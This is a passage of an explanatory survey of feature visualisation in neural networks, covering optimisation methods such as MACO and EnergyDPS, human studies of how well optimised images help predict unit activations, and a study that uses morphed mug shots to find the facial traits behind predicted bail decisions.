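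Unit 55 in layer mixed4e is harder to name because the diverse pictures and the photographs show cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things with no evident connection. Unit 9 in mixed5a is different because the things it responds to are all kinds of ball. A viewer who saw only the cat would confidently call unit 55 a cat detector and miss much of what activates it.

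By pushing the pictures to differ, the term can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, or separate the pictures in unnatural ways. Someone looking at the ball unit might want footballs in one picture and tennis balls in another, but the formula doesn't require that. Nguyen and colleagues also ask how different the pictures should be, and by what measure. The number of meanings a viewer sees therefore depends partly on the researcher's settings.

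Unit 55 led Olah and colleagues to doubt that single neurons are the right things to visualise. They optimised pictures for combinations of neurons too, and found that adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gave a black-and-white mosaic. Random combinations often looked meaningful, but less often than single neurons did. They said they had almost no idea how to choose meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones exist. They also wrote that feature visualisation would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself and needed to be used with other tools.

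### Deeper networks and MACO

GoogLeNet is small by later standards. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that the 2017 procedure fails on modern classifiers however many random transformations it uses. They made ten pictures for each ImageNet category with a vision transformer, a type of network that combines information from all over the image at every layer. On average, the fine waves in these pictures were much stronger than in real photographs, which they had not seen in older networks.

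Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave. A wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its crests fall. The image is

x = F⁻¹(r · exp(iφ))

MACO fixes r at its average over a collection of real photographs and adjusts only the phase φ. Experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly from phase motivated this choice. The change halves the number of values to optimise, removes the need to choose λ, and leaves only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

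Fel and colleagues report that MACO scores better than the older procedure on their own benchmark, which covers only the classifier's final outputs. They left out methods with learned priors, because a prior forces pictures to look natural and those methods would automatically score best on realism. Every picture MACO makes contains the same amount of fine detail, so if one unit responds most to clear sky and another to gravel, MACO cannot show the difference by making the first picture smoother overall.

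Zhu and Cangelosi (*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, 2025) had more success with waves of unrestricted strength. They describe red-and-black spots for "ladybug" in all four networks, including two types on which Fel and colleagues say the older method fails. The vision transformer's pictures were more abstract and diffuse. Zhu and Cangelosi judged the pictures by eye, so the two teams may disagree more about what counts as readable than about the results.

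MACO is still used. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to visualise groups of neurons that contribute to a classifier's decision. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) object that existing methods still produce repetitive patterns and artefacts. They steer the search towards the statistics that real photographs produce inside the network, and report improvements across several architectures. They also enlarged MACO's pictures from 224 to 1,024 pixels across and found them more readable, but the larger pictures scored no better on three automatic measures.

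### Sampling realistic pictures instead of finding the best one

All these methods search for a maximum. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that the maximum may be unlike anything typical. For example, if we draw 154,587 independent numbers from a standard Gaussian, the single most probable result is all zeros, which would be a plain grey image, but every actual draw looks like noise.

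They look instead for a whole distribution of pictures, q, that stays as close as possible to the distribution of ordinary pictures, p, while the activation s(x) averages at least some chosen level. If "close" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the answer is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how strongly activation affects them. With β = 1, the probability of a picture with an activation of 3, relative to one with an activation of 0, becomes about 20 times what it was before.

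Zhou and colleagues call this a soft constraint, because individual pictures may fall below the chosen level. Collecting the most active photographs imposes a hard constraint. Suppose activations on ordinary pictures follow a standard Gaussian and we want an average of 3. The hard constraint then keeps only pictures above about 2.69, and roughly 80% of those lie within 0.5 of that cut-off. The soft constraint produces a Gaussian centred on 3, with most activations between 1 and 5. It also stays closer to ordinary pictures, with a divergence of 4.5 rather than 5.6. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the same average activation, the soft constraint never produces a distribution further from p than the hard one does.

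A diffusion model trained on ImageNet stands in for p, which has no known formula. At each denoising step, the method, called EnergyDPS, predicts the finished picture, measures the activation on it, and shifts the noisy picture slightly in the direction that would raise the activation. The result is only approximate, because the exact correction involves quantities that nobody can compute.

Zhou and colleagues also visualised features instead of individual neurons. They obtained these features with a variant of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, the features, of which only a few are active at once. The aim is to have separate features for the cats, foxes and cars that a polysemantic unit responds to. The activations came from DINOv3, an image network trained without category labels. In one check, the language model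 GPT-5.4 rated the picture sets of 74 out of 100 random features as having a reasonably clear shared idea, compared with 28 out of 100 random neurons.

The main comparison covered 100 random features. DiffExplainer, a rival method, searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce pictures that strongly activate the feature. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of picture quality. For the last column, four people saw sets of four pictures and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the pictures in each set shared an idea.

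| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 2.0 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.8 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.9 |

The clarity figures are averages of the four raters' separate scores. The paper's summary gives slightly different values (1.92, 1.95 and 2.92), with EnergyDPS still first. The raters differed a great deal. One gave MACO 1.0 and EnergyDPS 3.6, while another gave them 2.8 and 2.9.

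The raters did not have to predict how a feature would respond to a new picture, so a clear idea of the feature could still be wrong. The automatic measures are even weaker evidence of accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, QualiCLIP fell to 0.48 and NRQM to 6.74. Both scores were still higher than MACO's, even though a face model is poorly suited to drawing a feature for tennis balls or candles.

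In another test, Zhou and colleagues guided the pictures towards both a feature and a text about a great white shark. As they increased the weight of the text, the content of the pictures changed markedly, but the feature's activation stayed between about 16 and 18. Very different pictures can therefore activate a feature about equally, and the prior strongly influences which of them the viewer sees. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior of natural photographs may hide unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

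Their method can also show what a feature responds to between its minimum and maximum activation. For one feature, pictures with low activation contain green surfaces and painted lines, like a tennis court, often with no visible ball. As the activation rises, a tennis ball appears and gradually dominates the picture, while the surroundings vary more. Someone who saw only a maximising picture would have associated the feature with tennis balls and missed its connection to the court.

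Minimising pictures reveal little about such features. One such feature averaged about 0.001 on ordinary generated pictures and 16 on strongly guided ones, so almost any picture would serve as its minimum.

Each EnergyDPS picture takes 96 seconds to generate on a powerful graphics processor, twice as long as a MACO picture. In the same comparison, searching ImageNet for the photographs that most activate a feature took over an hour per feature, although a single pass through the collection could record activations for many features at once.

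### Features inside a diffusion model

Feature visualisation can also be applied to diffusion models, because the network takes in a noisy picture at every step and its units respond to that input. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied it to one layer of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles, and compared the layer's raw channels with features from a sparse autoencoder.

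The model works on a compressed version of the picture, which they optimise directly. Its values normally lie between −3 and 3, and larger ones decode into glaring colours, so they penalise values outside this range. A feature may behave differently early and late in the denoising, so they find up to three time steps at which it is most often among the strongest features and make a separate picture for each.

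Starting from noise failed on every channel and feature tested. The optimisation instead starts from a picture that the model generates while the feature is amplified, a technique called steering. This risks confusing what the feature causes, which the starting picture shows, with what it responds to, which the optimisation is meant to find. The results for feature 9984 suggest that the optimisation did more than copy the starting picture. Steering gave greyish strokes with no consistent diagonal, but the optimised pictures had colourful strokes running from top left to bottom right at every chosen time step. The training pictures that activate the feature share this diagonal but no object or texture, so a viewer who saw only them could easily miss it. A simple test would be to mirror those pictures, which should lower the activation if the feature responds to the diagonal's direction.

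Feature 10331 gave human figures at two of its three time steps, and at the third the picture stayed close to its starting point. The raw channels were harder to interpret. One mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and another gave butterfly shapes at one time step and noise at the others. The search did activate them, since the first reached 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal operation.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the results by eye and left measurement to later work. They also chose the settings by looking at the results. Where the effect of adding noise during optimisation was unclear, they tried each feature with and without noise and kept the better picture. Such choices can change what a feature appears to mean. Feature 14 produced a muddy texture like a crowd under weak regularisation, but cables under stronger random transformations. They prefer the cables because the training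 pictures that activate the feature contain similar structures. Without those pictures, a viewer would have no good way to choose.

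## Do optimised images help people predict a unit?

The researchers in the previous section mostly judged their pictures by looking at them. But a picture can look meaningful even if the viewer can't use it to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure how well pictures help people make this prediction for units in the middle of a network. Optimised images helped, but ordinary photographs helped more.

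### Choosing between two photographs

Each question was about one channel of GoogLeNet. Participants saw two test photographs, one from those that activate the channel most and one from those that activate it least, and had to pick the one with the higher activation. In two of the three conditions, participants also saw nine reference images with very high activation and nine with very low activation. These were photographs in one condition and optimised images made with the 2017 procedure in the other. The third condition had no reference images. Participants learned the right answer after each choice.

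Ten people familiar with this kind of network answered questions about 45 channels. They were right 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with optimised images. Without reference images, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they answered correctly, they were more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images.

In a second experiment, Borowski and colleagues varied the references. They tested 23 participants, 13 of them with no background in the subject, and found no significant difference between newcomers and experts. Given a single highly activating image, people scored 73% with a photograph and about 65% with an optimised image. With all eighteen references, the scores were 91% and 72%. The extra references added 18 points for photographs but only about 7 for optimised images. Some participants in the first experiment said the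 low-activation references had been important to their decisions, since recognising either the low or the high test photograph was enough to answer the question.

People did only slightly better on nine channels chosen as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not significant for either kind of reference image. The comparison is relevant because critics had suspected that published pictures show unusually readable units.

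Photographs had an advantage that may have little to do with understanding. The high-activation photographs, both references and test pictures, came from the top 110 of a collection of 50,000. A participant could match a test picture to a similar reference without knowing what the channel detects, as people did with exemplars in the slider study. Borowski and colleagues answer that photographs are the right test because such explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural images. That justifies the choice of test, but some of the 92% may still come from matching.

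Results also varied widely between channels, which the averages don't show. For one channel, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimised images, while nine did with photographs. For another, these numbers were reversed. Ten answers per channel are too few to rely on, but they suggest that each display sometimes works where the other fails. Borowski and colleagues add that they were often surprised when participants found the right photograph, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it.

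### Covering part of a photograph

The main argument for optimised images is that they separate what drives a unit from what usually appears with it, as in the example of the bird and the branch. If they do, they should help people predict how the unit's response changes when part of a photograph is hidden. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

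They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered in a flat colour. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other it was where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to say which copy activates the unit more. Five groups, each with 50 online participants, had different references:

- no references
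- nine optimised images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four optimised images
- photographs blurred everywhere except for the patch that mattered most to the unit

People scored 60% without references and 67% with optimised images (the paper's summary gives 68%). The three groups given other references scored between 66% and 67%. Each group with references did significantly better than the group without them, but optimised images were not significantly better than the other references.

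The group without references could beat 50% because a unit often responds to the main object in a photograph. Someone who always chose the copy with the most prominent object left visible would score about 63%. The group with references scored only about four points higher than that.

The result is harder to interpret because people did no better with the blurred photographs, even though these directly marked the part of the picture that drives the unit. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The task may leave little room for improvement. Scores tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, and when the effects are nearly equal, no reference image could help much. The experiment does not support the claim that optimised images are better at showing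 causes, but it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that a square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters. For example, a unit for eyes and a unit for faces might respond almost identically when the square hides most of the head.

### Newer networks and harder questions

Both of these studies used GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants and 767 units. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million learned constants, and some were trained on about a million labelled photographs, others on 400 million pictures from the web. The larger networks might be expected to be easier to understand, because each unit can have a narrower role when there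 are more of them.

With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network, and no newer network's units were easier to predict than GoogLeNet's. Those of two recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder. Photographs helped more than optimised images in every comparison.

Scores with optimised images tended to be lower for networks that classify photographs more accurately. Some of this decline may come from the procedure used to make the images, which researchers had developed on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues set the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term separately for each network, but they couldn't revisit every choice. Fel and colleagues, who developed MACO, reported in the same year that the older procedure fails on modern classifiers. Problems with the procedure can't explain the results with photographs, which involve no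 optimisation, and those scores didn't improve for more accurate networks either.

One of the networks was a ResNet-50 with extra training to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Its optimised images helped people significantly more than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and more than those of any other network except GoogLeNet. This fits the earlier explanation of why plain optimisation produces speckle, since the search has fewer ways to raise the activation with noise if the network is unaffected by tiny coordinated changes. Photographs were still far more helpful for this network.

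Zimmermann and colleagues then made the questions harder for two of the networks by keeping the same references but taking the test photographs from less extreme parts of each unit's range. At the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with reference photographs and almost to chance with optimised images. Units that had been easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict at these less extreme levels.

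They describe this as a slight increase in difficulty, but it is larger than that. If a unit's activations on a million photographs followed a bell curve, the highest would be nearly 5 standard deviations above the average and the 99th percentile only 2.3, so the easier test would have used photographs with activations about twice as far above the average. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do. People who can't recognise its activation as high have learned something about the unit's rare extremes but very little about how it responds to the photographs a network usually receives.

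One possible explanation is that a unit might respond to one thing at the very top of its range and to another just below. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a separate bump at the top of the distribution of activations, which might indicate this, but found that it tapered off smoothly.

### Scores that need no human participants

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop a program that predicts how well people will understand a unit. The program's score could also be added to a network's training objective, which would push the network towards units that people can interpret.

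They tested whether either of two simple measures tracked people's scores, and neither did so reliably. The first was how tightly a unit's activation concentrates in one part of the picture, because people might find a single clear spot easier to identify. The second was how rarely the unit is active, because a unit that responds to one very particular thing might be easier to name.

Researchers usually use accuracy as the automatic measure of a direction through many units. To find a direction for "horse", for example, they fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to a layer's activations, much as InterFaceGAN did for age. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show why high accuracy on new photographs is not a safe sign that the direction is right, though researchers often treat it as one. They collected photographs without horses that a horse probe had wrongly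 accepted, and trained a second probe to recognise those photographs. Because none of its positive examples contained a horse, the second probe could only learn things that tend to accompany or resemble horses.

Across 148 concepts in a ResNet-50, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy at detecting their concepts, and the probes trained on mistakes averaged 74%. Guessing would give 50%. The two directions for each concept were also similar, with an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same rooms. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy may therefore come from surroundings and lookalikes.

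Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose other measures, based on accuracy in hard cases, agreement with the object's outline in the picture, and robustness to altered images. These check whether a direction matches a concept someone has already named, so they are of little use for a unit whose meaning nobody has guessed. They also don't measure whether a person shown the direction would understand it.

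### How a network processes an optimised image

An optimised image could activate its target unit through different earlier units than photographs do. For example, it might give a high score for "cat" without activating the earlier units that respond to ears and paws in photographs of cats. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked for this in GoogLeNet. They used the final-layer units because each has a known category.

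For every layer, they measured how similarly two images activate the units, by ranking the units from most to least active on each image and correlating the two rankings. They then placed the optimised images on a scale:

similarity = (s_optimised − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

Here s_optimised is the average correlation between a category's photographs and its optimised images, s_same is the correlation between two photographs of the same category, and s_different is that between photographs of different categories. If two cat photographs correlate at 0.50, a cat photograph and a pizza photograph at 0.30, and a cat photograph and an optimised cat at 0.32, the similarity is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the network processes the optimised cat just like another cat photograph.

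In the first two thirds of the layers, the score was close to 0, meaning that the optimised image for "cat" was about as similar to a cat photograph as a picture of a flower or a pizza. The score rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image could differ from photographs in fine detail without being misleading. But they argue that it should at least match photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects, and conclude that these images don't explain how the network processes photographs.

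Optimised images are supposed to leave out things that merely accompany an object, which could lower the score. For example, photographs of aeroplanes usually include sky, and an optimised aeroplane without sky will not activate the units for sky. But the photographs in a category also share the object itself, so missing backgrounds are unlikely to bring the score all the way to 0. A more serious limit is that the main test covered one network, one way of making the images, and only the category units at the end. It doesn't show whether an image optimised for a unit in the middle of the network has the same problem.

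Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can build a network whose feature visualisations are misleading while it behaves almost normally on photographs.

### What two extreme images can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues then asked what a viewer could infer from perfect images. In their theorem, the viewer knows the input x_max that activates a unit most, the input x_min that activates it least, and both activations, f_max and f_min. The viewer must predict the unit's activation f(x) for any other input x from this information.

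A viewer who ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, for many kinds of unit, no way of reading the images guarantees a smaller error. A second theorem covers the easier question of whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum, and the images don't guarantee a correct answer to that either.

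Two units that look at only two pixels show how this can happen. Each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

f(x_1, x_2) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2

g(x_1, x_2) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2

Units f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so they share the same maximising image and the same minimising image. When the first pixel is white and the second is black, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. A viewer with only the two extreme images can't tell which unit is which, so they can't say whether this input gives a high or low activation.

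If a unit has a single input pixel and its activation follows a straight line, knowing the activation at both ends is enough to work out everything in between. These units and units that never change are the only cases in the main results where the images allow exact prediction. A strict enough known limit on how quickly the activation can change between nearby inputs also helps with the easier question. The negative results cover units about which nothing is known, units in neural networks generally, and units in networks trained to minimise their errors on a set of examples. They also cover several mathematically simpler kinds, such as functions that only ever rise as their inputs rise.

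The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The viewer sees only one maximising and one minimising image, with no diverse set of images and no photographs. The prediction has to hold for every possible input, including random noise. The guarantee fails if even one other unit of the same kind has the same extreme images but behaves differently on other inputs, however unlikely training is to produce that unit.

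This last assumption leaves room for the reply that trained networks are not arbitrary functions. The theorem covers trained networks too, so being trained doesn't by itself exempt a network. But training on real photographs might produce units with regularities that make their extreme images informative about ordinary ones. The 82% accuracy in the study by Borowski and colleagues is evidence that such regularities exist in GoogLeNet, because people could not have done so well if the images were uninformative about photographs. That study tested photographs near the extremes, though, and the drop almost to chance at the 99th percentile suggests that the regularities don't help people much further down the range.

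Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks whose structure restricts what a unit can do, so that knowing what maximises a unit would help people predict more of its other behaviour. They also accept that better visualisations may require a method other than maximising a unit's activation.

### Suggesting an idea and testing it

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network but advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis. Olah and colleagues had already said in 2017 that it needed combining with other tools, so the two groups agree on this more than their papers' titles suggest.

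An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on explainable AI, gives a further reason for the same advice. As the researchers developed the method, they kept the changes that made the pictures easier to understand. The pictures are clear partly because of this selection, so their clarity isn't independent evidence that the units are easy to understand. The essay compares this with an experimenter who keeps altering a statistical analysis until the result is significant. Such an analysis can suggest a good idea, but testing it requires new data and a method fixed in advance. The essay concludes that the pictures show the most intelligible part of what a unit does.

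Unit 143 in GoogLeNet seemed to respond to dogs' heads until more diverse pictures suggested that it responds to fur. A researcher could test this by collecting photographs of fur coats and hairless dogs, predicting which will activate the unit more, and then running the network. The visualisation is useful if it leads someone to run this test, even if it would be a poor basis for a final answer.

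The method can also raise doubts about an idea somebody already has. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues say that people who train a probe for a chosen concept tend to assume it has found that concept, and rarely examine it as closely as they would an unnamed direction. The researchers use visualisations to look for differences in what their own probes have learned. Their deliberately faulty probes were still highly accurate, which suggests that telling a concept from the things that accompany it is a real difficulty, as defenders of optimised images have long argued. However, the occlusion study didn't find that optimised images help people do this.

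### The strongest activation and the clearest picture

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, found that the picture with the highest activation isn't always the one people would recognise most easily. This matters when choosing which picture to show after several runs, because the obvious choice is the one with the highest activation, which is what the optimisation maximises.

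The TRIBE v2 model predicts scanner-measured brain activity from the activations of a network trained on video. Bladon and Bent optimised still images to maximise the predicted activity of seven brain regions, using five random starting points for each region. One region was the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. All five images for this region had features such as eyes, noses or jaws. But the image with the highest predicted activity was not clearly the most face-like, and the cleanest face the method produced had lower predicted activity. Bladon and Bent therefore call activation a weak guide to how interpretable an image is.

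Their comparison of colour and greyscale images supports the same conclusion. The colour image scored 0.343 in the model's units and the greyscale one 0.339. The colour image had a tint and a layer of fine texture over the face, which Bladon and Bent attribute to the search using the extra freedom. The one photograph of a real face they tried scored 0.080, about a quarter as much as the optimised images, although a person would easily pick it as the better picture of a face.

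Lower activation doesn't make an image clearer in general. Borowski and colleagues found that optimised images usually activated GoogLeNet's channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When they stopped optimising at the photographs' activation level, the images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful. Recognisable shapes appeared only at activations well above that level, but the results of Bladon and Bent suggest that aiming for the highest possible activation doesn't reliably make them clearer.

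The evidence from the brain model is slight, because Bladon and Bent were the only people who judged the faces and had only a few runs to compare. They recommend inspecting several runs to choose representative pictures, and they did this for their main figure, replacing one of its face images with the clearest face they had obtained. Choosing pictures this way is reasonable for illustrating a region whose function is already known, but it assumes that the person choosing knows what to look for.

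The pictures didn't match the known answer for another of their regions, the parahippocampal place area. Neuroscientists associate it with scenes and buildings, but all five optimised images consisted of straight, mostly parallel lines, and Bladon and Bent decline to call them anything more than that. If the region's function had been unknown, a viewer might well have labelled it a stripe detector, and choosing the clearest of the five pictures would only have made the label look more convincing.

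## Morphed faces that show what a predictor of judges' decisions had learned

Geirhos and colleagues advise researchers to form ideas with visualisations and confirm them with other evidence. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) did both in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*. They trained a network to predict from a mug shot whether a judge would keep the person in jail until trial. They then used a generator to make pairs of faces with different predictions, and asked participants to name the difference between the faces. A second group of participants scored real mug shots for the trait that the first group had named.

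### Predicting the judge

In the United States, a judge decides within a day or two of an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the person will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected three years of arrest records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. Judges there detained about 23% of defendants.

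They trained the network on 22,696 cases and report results on 9,604 others, splitting the cases by person so the network couldn't score well by recognising a face from its training. They also set aside about 19,000 cases until the journal accepted the article, then repeated the main analyses on them and found similar results.

The network received only the pixels of the mug shot. Given one detained and one released defendant chosen at random, it scores the detained one higher 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that also uses the charge, criminal record, age and sex reaches 78.0%. By this measure, the face accounts for (0.625 − 0.5)/(0.780 − 0.5), or 45%, of the predictable part of the decision. Measured instead by the share of variation in decisions that each model explains, the face accounts for 27% of the predictable part.

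Judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The difference in detention rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points. These numbers describe how judges behave. They don't imply that people with certain faces commit more crimes, a reading the two economists explicitly reject.

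### Moving a face towards detention

Heat maps are a common way to explain an image network. They highlight the pixels that most affect its output. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried one on a network that predicts age, and it highlighted almost the whole face. Even a precise map would not show how the highlighted part has to change to affect the output. For example, a map of a cat detector might highlight the whiskers without showing whether longer or shorter ones look more like a cat's.

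Comparing real mug shots doesn't help much either, because real faces differ in so many ways. Suppose faces vary in 100 yes-or-no traits, each present in half of all faces, and only one trait affects judges. Two random faces then differ in about 50 traits, so a viewer who picks out one difference will almost always pick an irrelevant one.

The economists therefore made pairs of synthetic faces that differ as little as possible except in the prediction. They trained a GAN on mug shots, so that it would produce faces in that format and not, for example, celebrity portraits. They picked a random point z_0 in its latent space as the baseline case and moved it in small steps:

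z_{t+1} = z_t + ε · ∂m(G(z_t))/∂z_t

G is the generator and m is the predicted probability of detention. Reversing the sign of the step lowers the prediction. A finished morph takes hundreds of steps. In one published example, the prediction rises from 13% to 41% across a strip of faces.

This is feature visualisation with a learned image prior, applied to the network's final output and started from a particular face. The prior is essential because when the economists followed the age network's gradient through pixels instead of latent numbers, the predicted age changed but the picture stopped looking like a face. The method differs from a face slider in that it recalculates the direction at every step instead of using one direction for all faces.

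### Asking strangers for a name

Ludwig and Mullainathan had outsiders name the differences between the morphed faces instead of doing it themselves. Researchers may see their own ideas in an ambiguous picture and credit the procedure with finding those ideas, a risk the two compare to an inkblot test. An answer that many outsiders give independently is less likely to come from one person's imagination.

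They first tried the procedure on age, where they already knew what the difference was. Participants saw 50 pairs of faces morphed by predicted age. Participants weren't told what differed, but they saw the right answer after each guess. Over the last 40 pairs, they picked the older face 97.8% of the time. When asked to describe the difference, 81.5% of participants mentioned age or hair colour.

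For detention, 54 people each saw 50 pairs of faces from a bank of 100 pairs and guessed which defendant would go to jail, with a small payment for each correct answer. Their accuracy began near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. In a separate task with real mug shots, people had scored 51.4%.

The gap between 67% and 51.4% overstates how much the morphing helped. For real mug shots, the right answer was the judge's decision, and the network itself would get only 62.5% of random pairs right. It would probably do worse on the pairs people saw, which were matched on sex, race and age group. No judge had ruled on the synthetic faces, so the right answer for those was the network's prediction, and the morphing had pushed the predictions for the two faces in each pair far apart. People's improvement during the task is better evidence, because they could learn from feedback only if the pairs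 shared a consistent difference.

Participants then described what they had seen. Common words included "shaved", "cleaner", "scruffy" and "moustache". Three research assistants who didn't know the study's findings sorted the comments into categories, and a comment counted only if at least two of them agreed. Nearly 40% of participants described how well-groomed the person looked. Whether people named grooming didn't depend much on which faces they saw, since participants who shared few pairs with someone who had named it did so almost as often as everyone else.

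### Testing the name on real photographs

Agreement alone doesn't show that the name is right, because many people can misread the same picture in the same way. The economists therefore asked 343 new people to score almost 33,000 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale, and compared the scores with the network's predictions for those photographs. If "well-groomed" had been a misreading of the morphs, the scores and predictions should have been unrelated.

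Grooming was weakly related to the predictions. A face one standard deviation better groomed had a predicted detention rate 1.7 percentage points lower, and grooming alone explained 2.5% of the variation in the predictions. Disagreement among raters makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Two raters' scores for the same faces correlated at only 0.14, so even an average of the roughly eleven scores per face in this analysis is imprecise. With the usual correction for this noise, the share explained would be closer to 4%.

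With thousands of photographs, many facial traits would have a statistically significant relationship with the network's predictions, so the size of the effect matters more. Ludwig and Mullainathan had also collected ratings of attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness, which psychologists already knew to influence how people judge faces. The table shows how much of the variation in the network's predictions each set of traits explains. It includes a second trait, "heavy-faced", which came from another round of morphs.

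| Traits | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Sex | 19.5% |
| Sex, age, race and skin tone | 20.4% |
| Those four and the four psychological traits | 22.0% |
| Those four and grooming | 23.1% |
| Those four, grooming and heavy-facedness | 26.7% |
| All of the above and people's guesses about the judge | 27.3% |

Adding grooming to the demographic traits explains another 2.7 points of the variation in the network's predictions, compared with 1.6 points for the four psychological traits together. Heavy-facedness adds another 3.6. The morphs therefore led people to traits that explain more of the network's predictions than the ones researchers already had. But almost three quarters of the variation remains unexplained, and some of it may be noise.

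Because the network makes mistakes, a trait could also explain its predictions without being related to judges' decisions. The economists therefore compared the scores with real decisions. Judges detained the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced. After the economists accounted for the other traits and people's guesses, the estimate for heavy-facedness hardly changed, but the estimate for grooming fell by half and was only borderline statistically significant. The evidence that grooming helps predict judges' decisions beyond those other factors is therefore weaker than the evidence that it helps explain the network's predictions.

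Calling GoogLeNet's unit 143 a fur detector is the same kind of guess as calling a morph "scruffier". This study tested the guess on unaltered photographs, scored by people who weren't looking at the morphs, and the test could have shown it to be wrong. The sliders and optimised images in the earlier sections rarely went through such a test, which requires a trait that people can score and a model that gives a prediction for any real example.

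The names were also new to people who work in the courts. Fifteen staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society said that judges respond to criminal records and misunderstand the law, but race was the only aspect of appearance they mentioned. After looking at pairs of mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. In this small sample, their guesses and the network's predictions each explained about 1.7% of the variation in decisions. Together they explained 3.4%, so the staff and the network were apparently picking up different things.

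### Which traits stayed fixed

A morph changes whatever moves the prediction most, and for this network that would probably be sex. The predicted detention rate is about 12 percentage points higher for men than for women. Suppose each trait had its own latent dimension, with the dimensions independent and their effects linear. Each gradient step would then change the traits in proportion to the square roots of the shares of variation they explain:

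√(19.5 / 2.5) ≈ 2.8

The face would move almost three times as far towards "male" as towards "badly groomed", measured in standard deviations. Participants would mostly report that a woman had turned into a man, which would reveal nothing new.

Race and age add less than a percentage point once we know the person's sex. They could still dominate what people report, since viewers notice a change in skin colour or age at once. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that the order in which traits emerge depends on how much each trait affects the prediction and how easily people see it.

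They say they aim to hold known factors constant, but the main article doesn't explain how they did this for the first round of morphs, only for the second. Some of the first-round words, such as "shaved" and "moustache", could partly reflect a drift between male and female faces. That drift is unlikely to explain these words fully. In the scores from real mug shots, the link between grooming and the predictions becomes slightly stronger when the analysis includes sex, so grooming is not just a stand-in for sex.

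In the second round, they wanted morphs in which grooming and skin tone stayed the same. The obvious method, which is also used to remove glasses from an age slider, is to subtract from each step the part that changes the predicted grooming. However, their best network for predicting grooming was off by 0.63 points on average, and the standard deviation between faces is only about 1 point. Over hundreds of steps, the errors would add up instead of cancelling, because every step moves towards higher predicted detention, which is associated with poor grooming.

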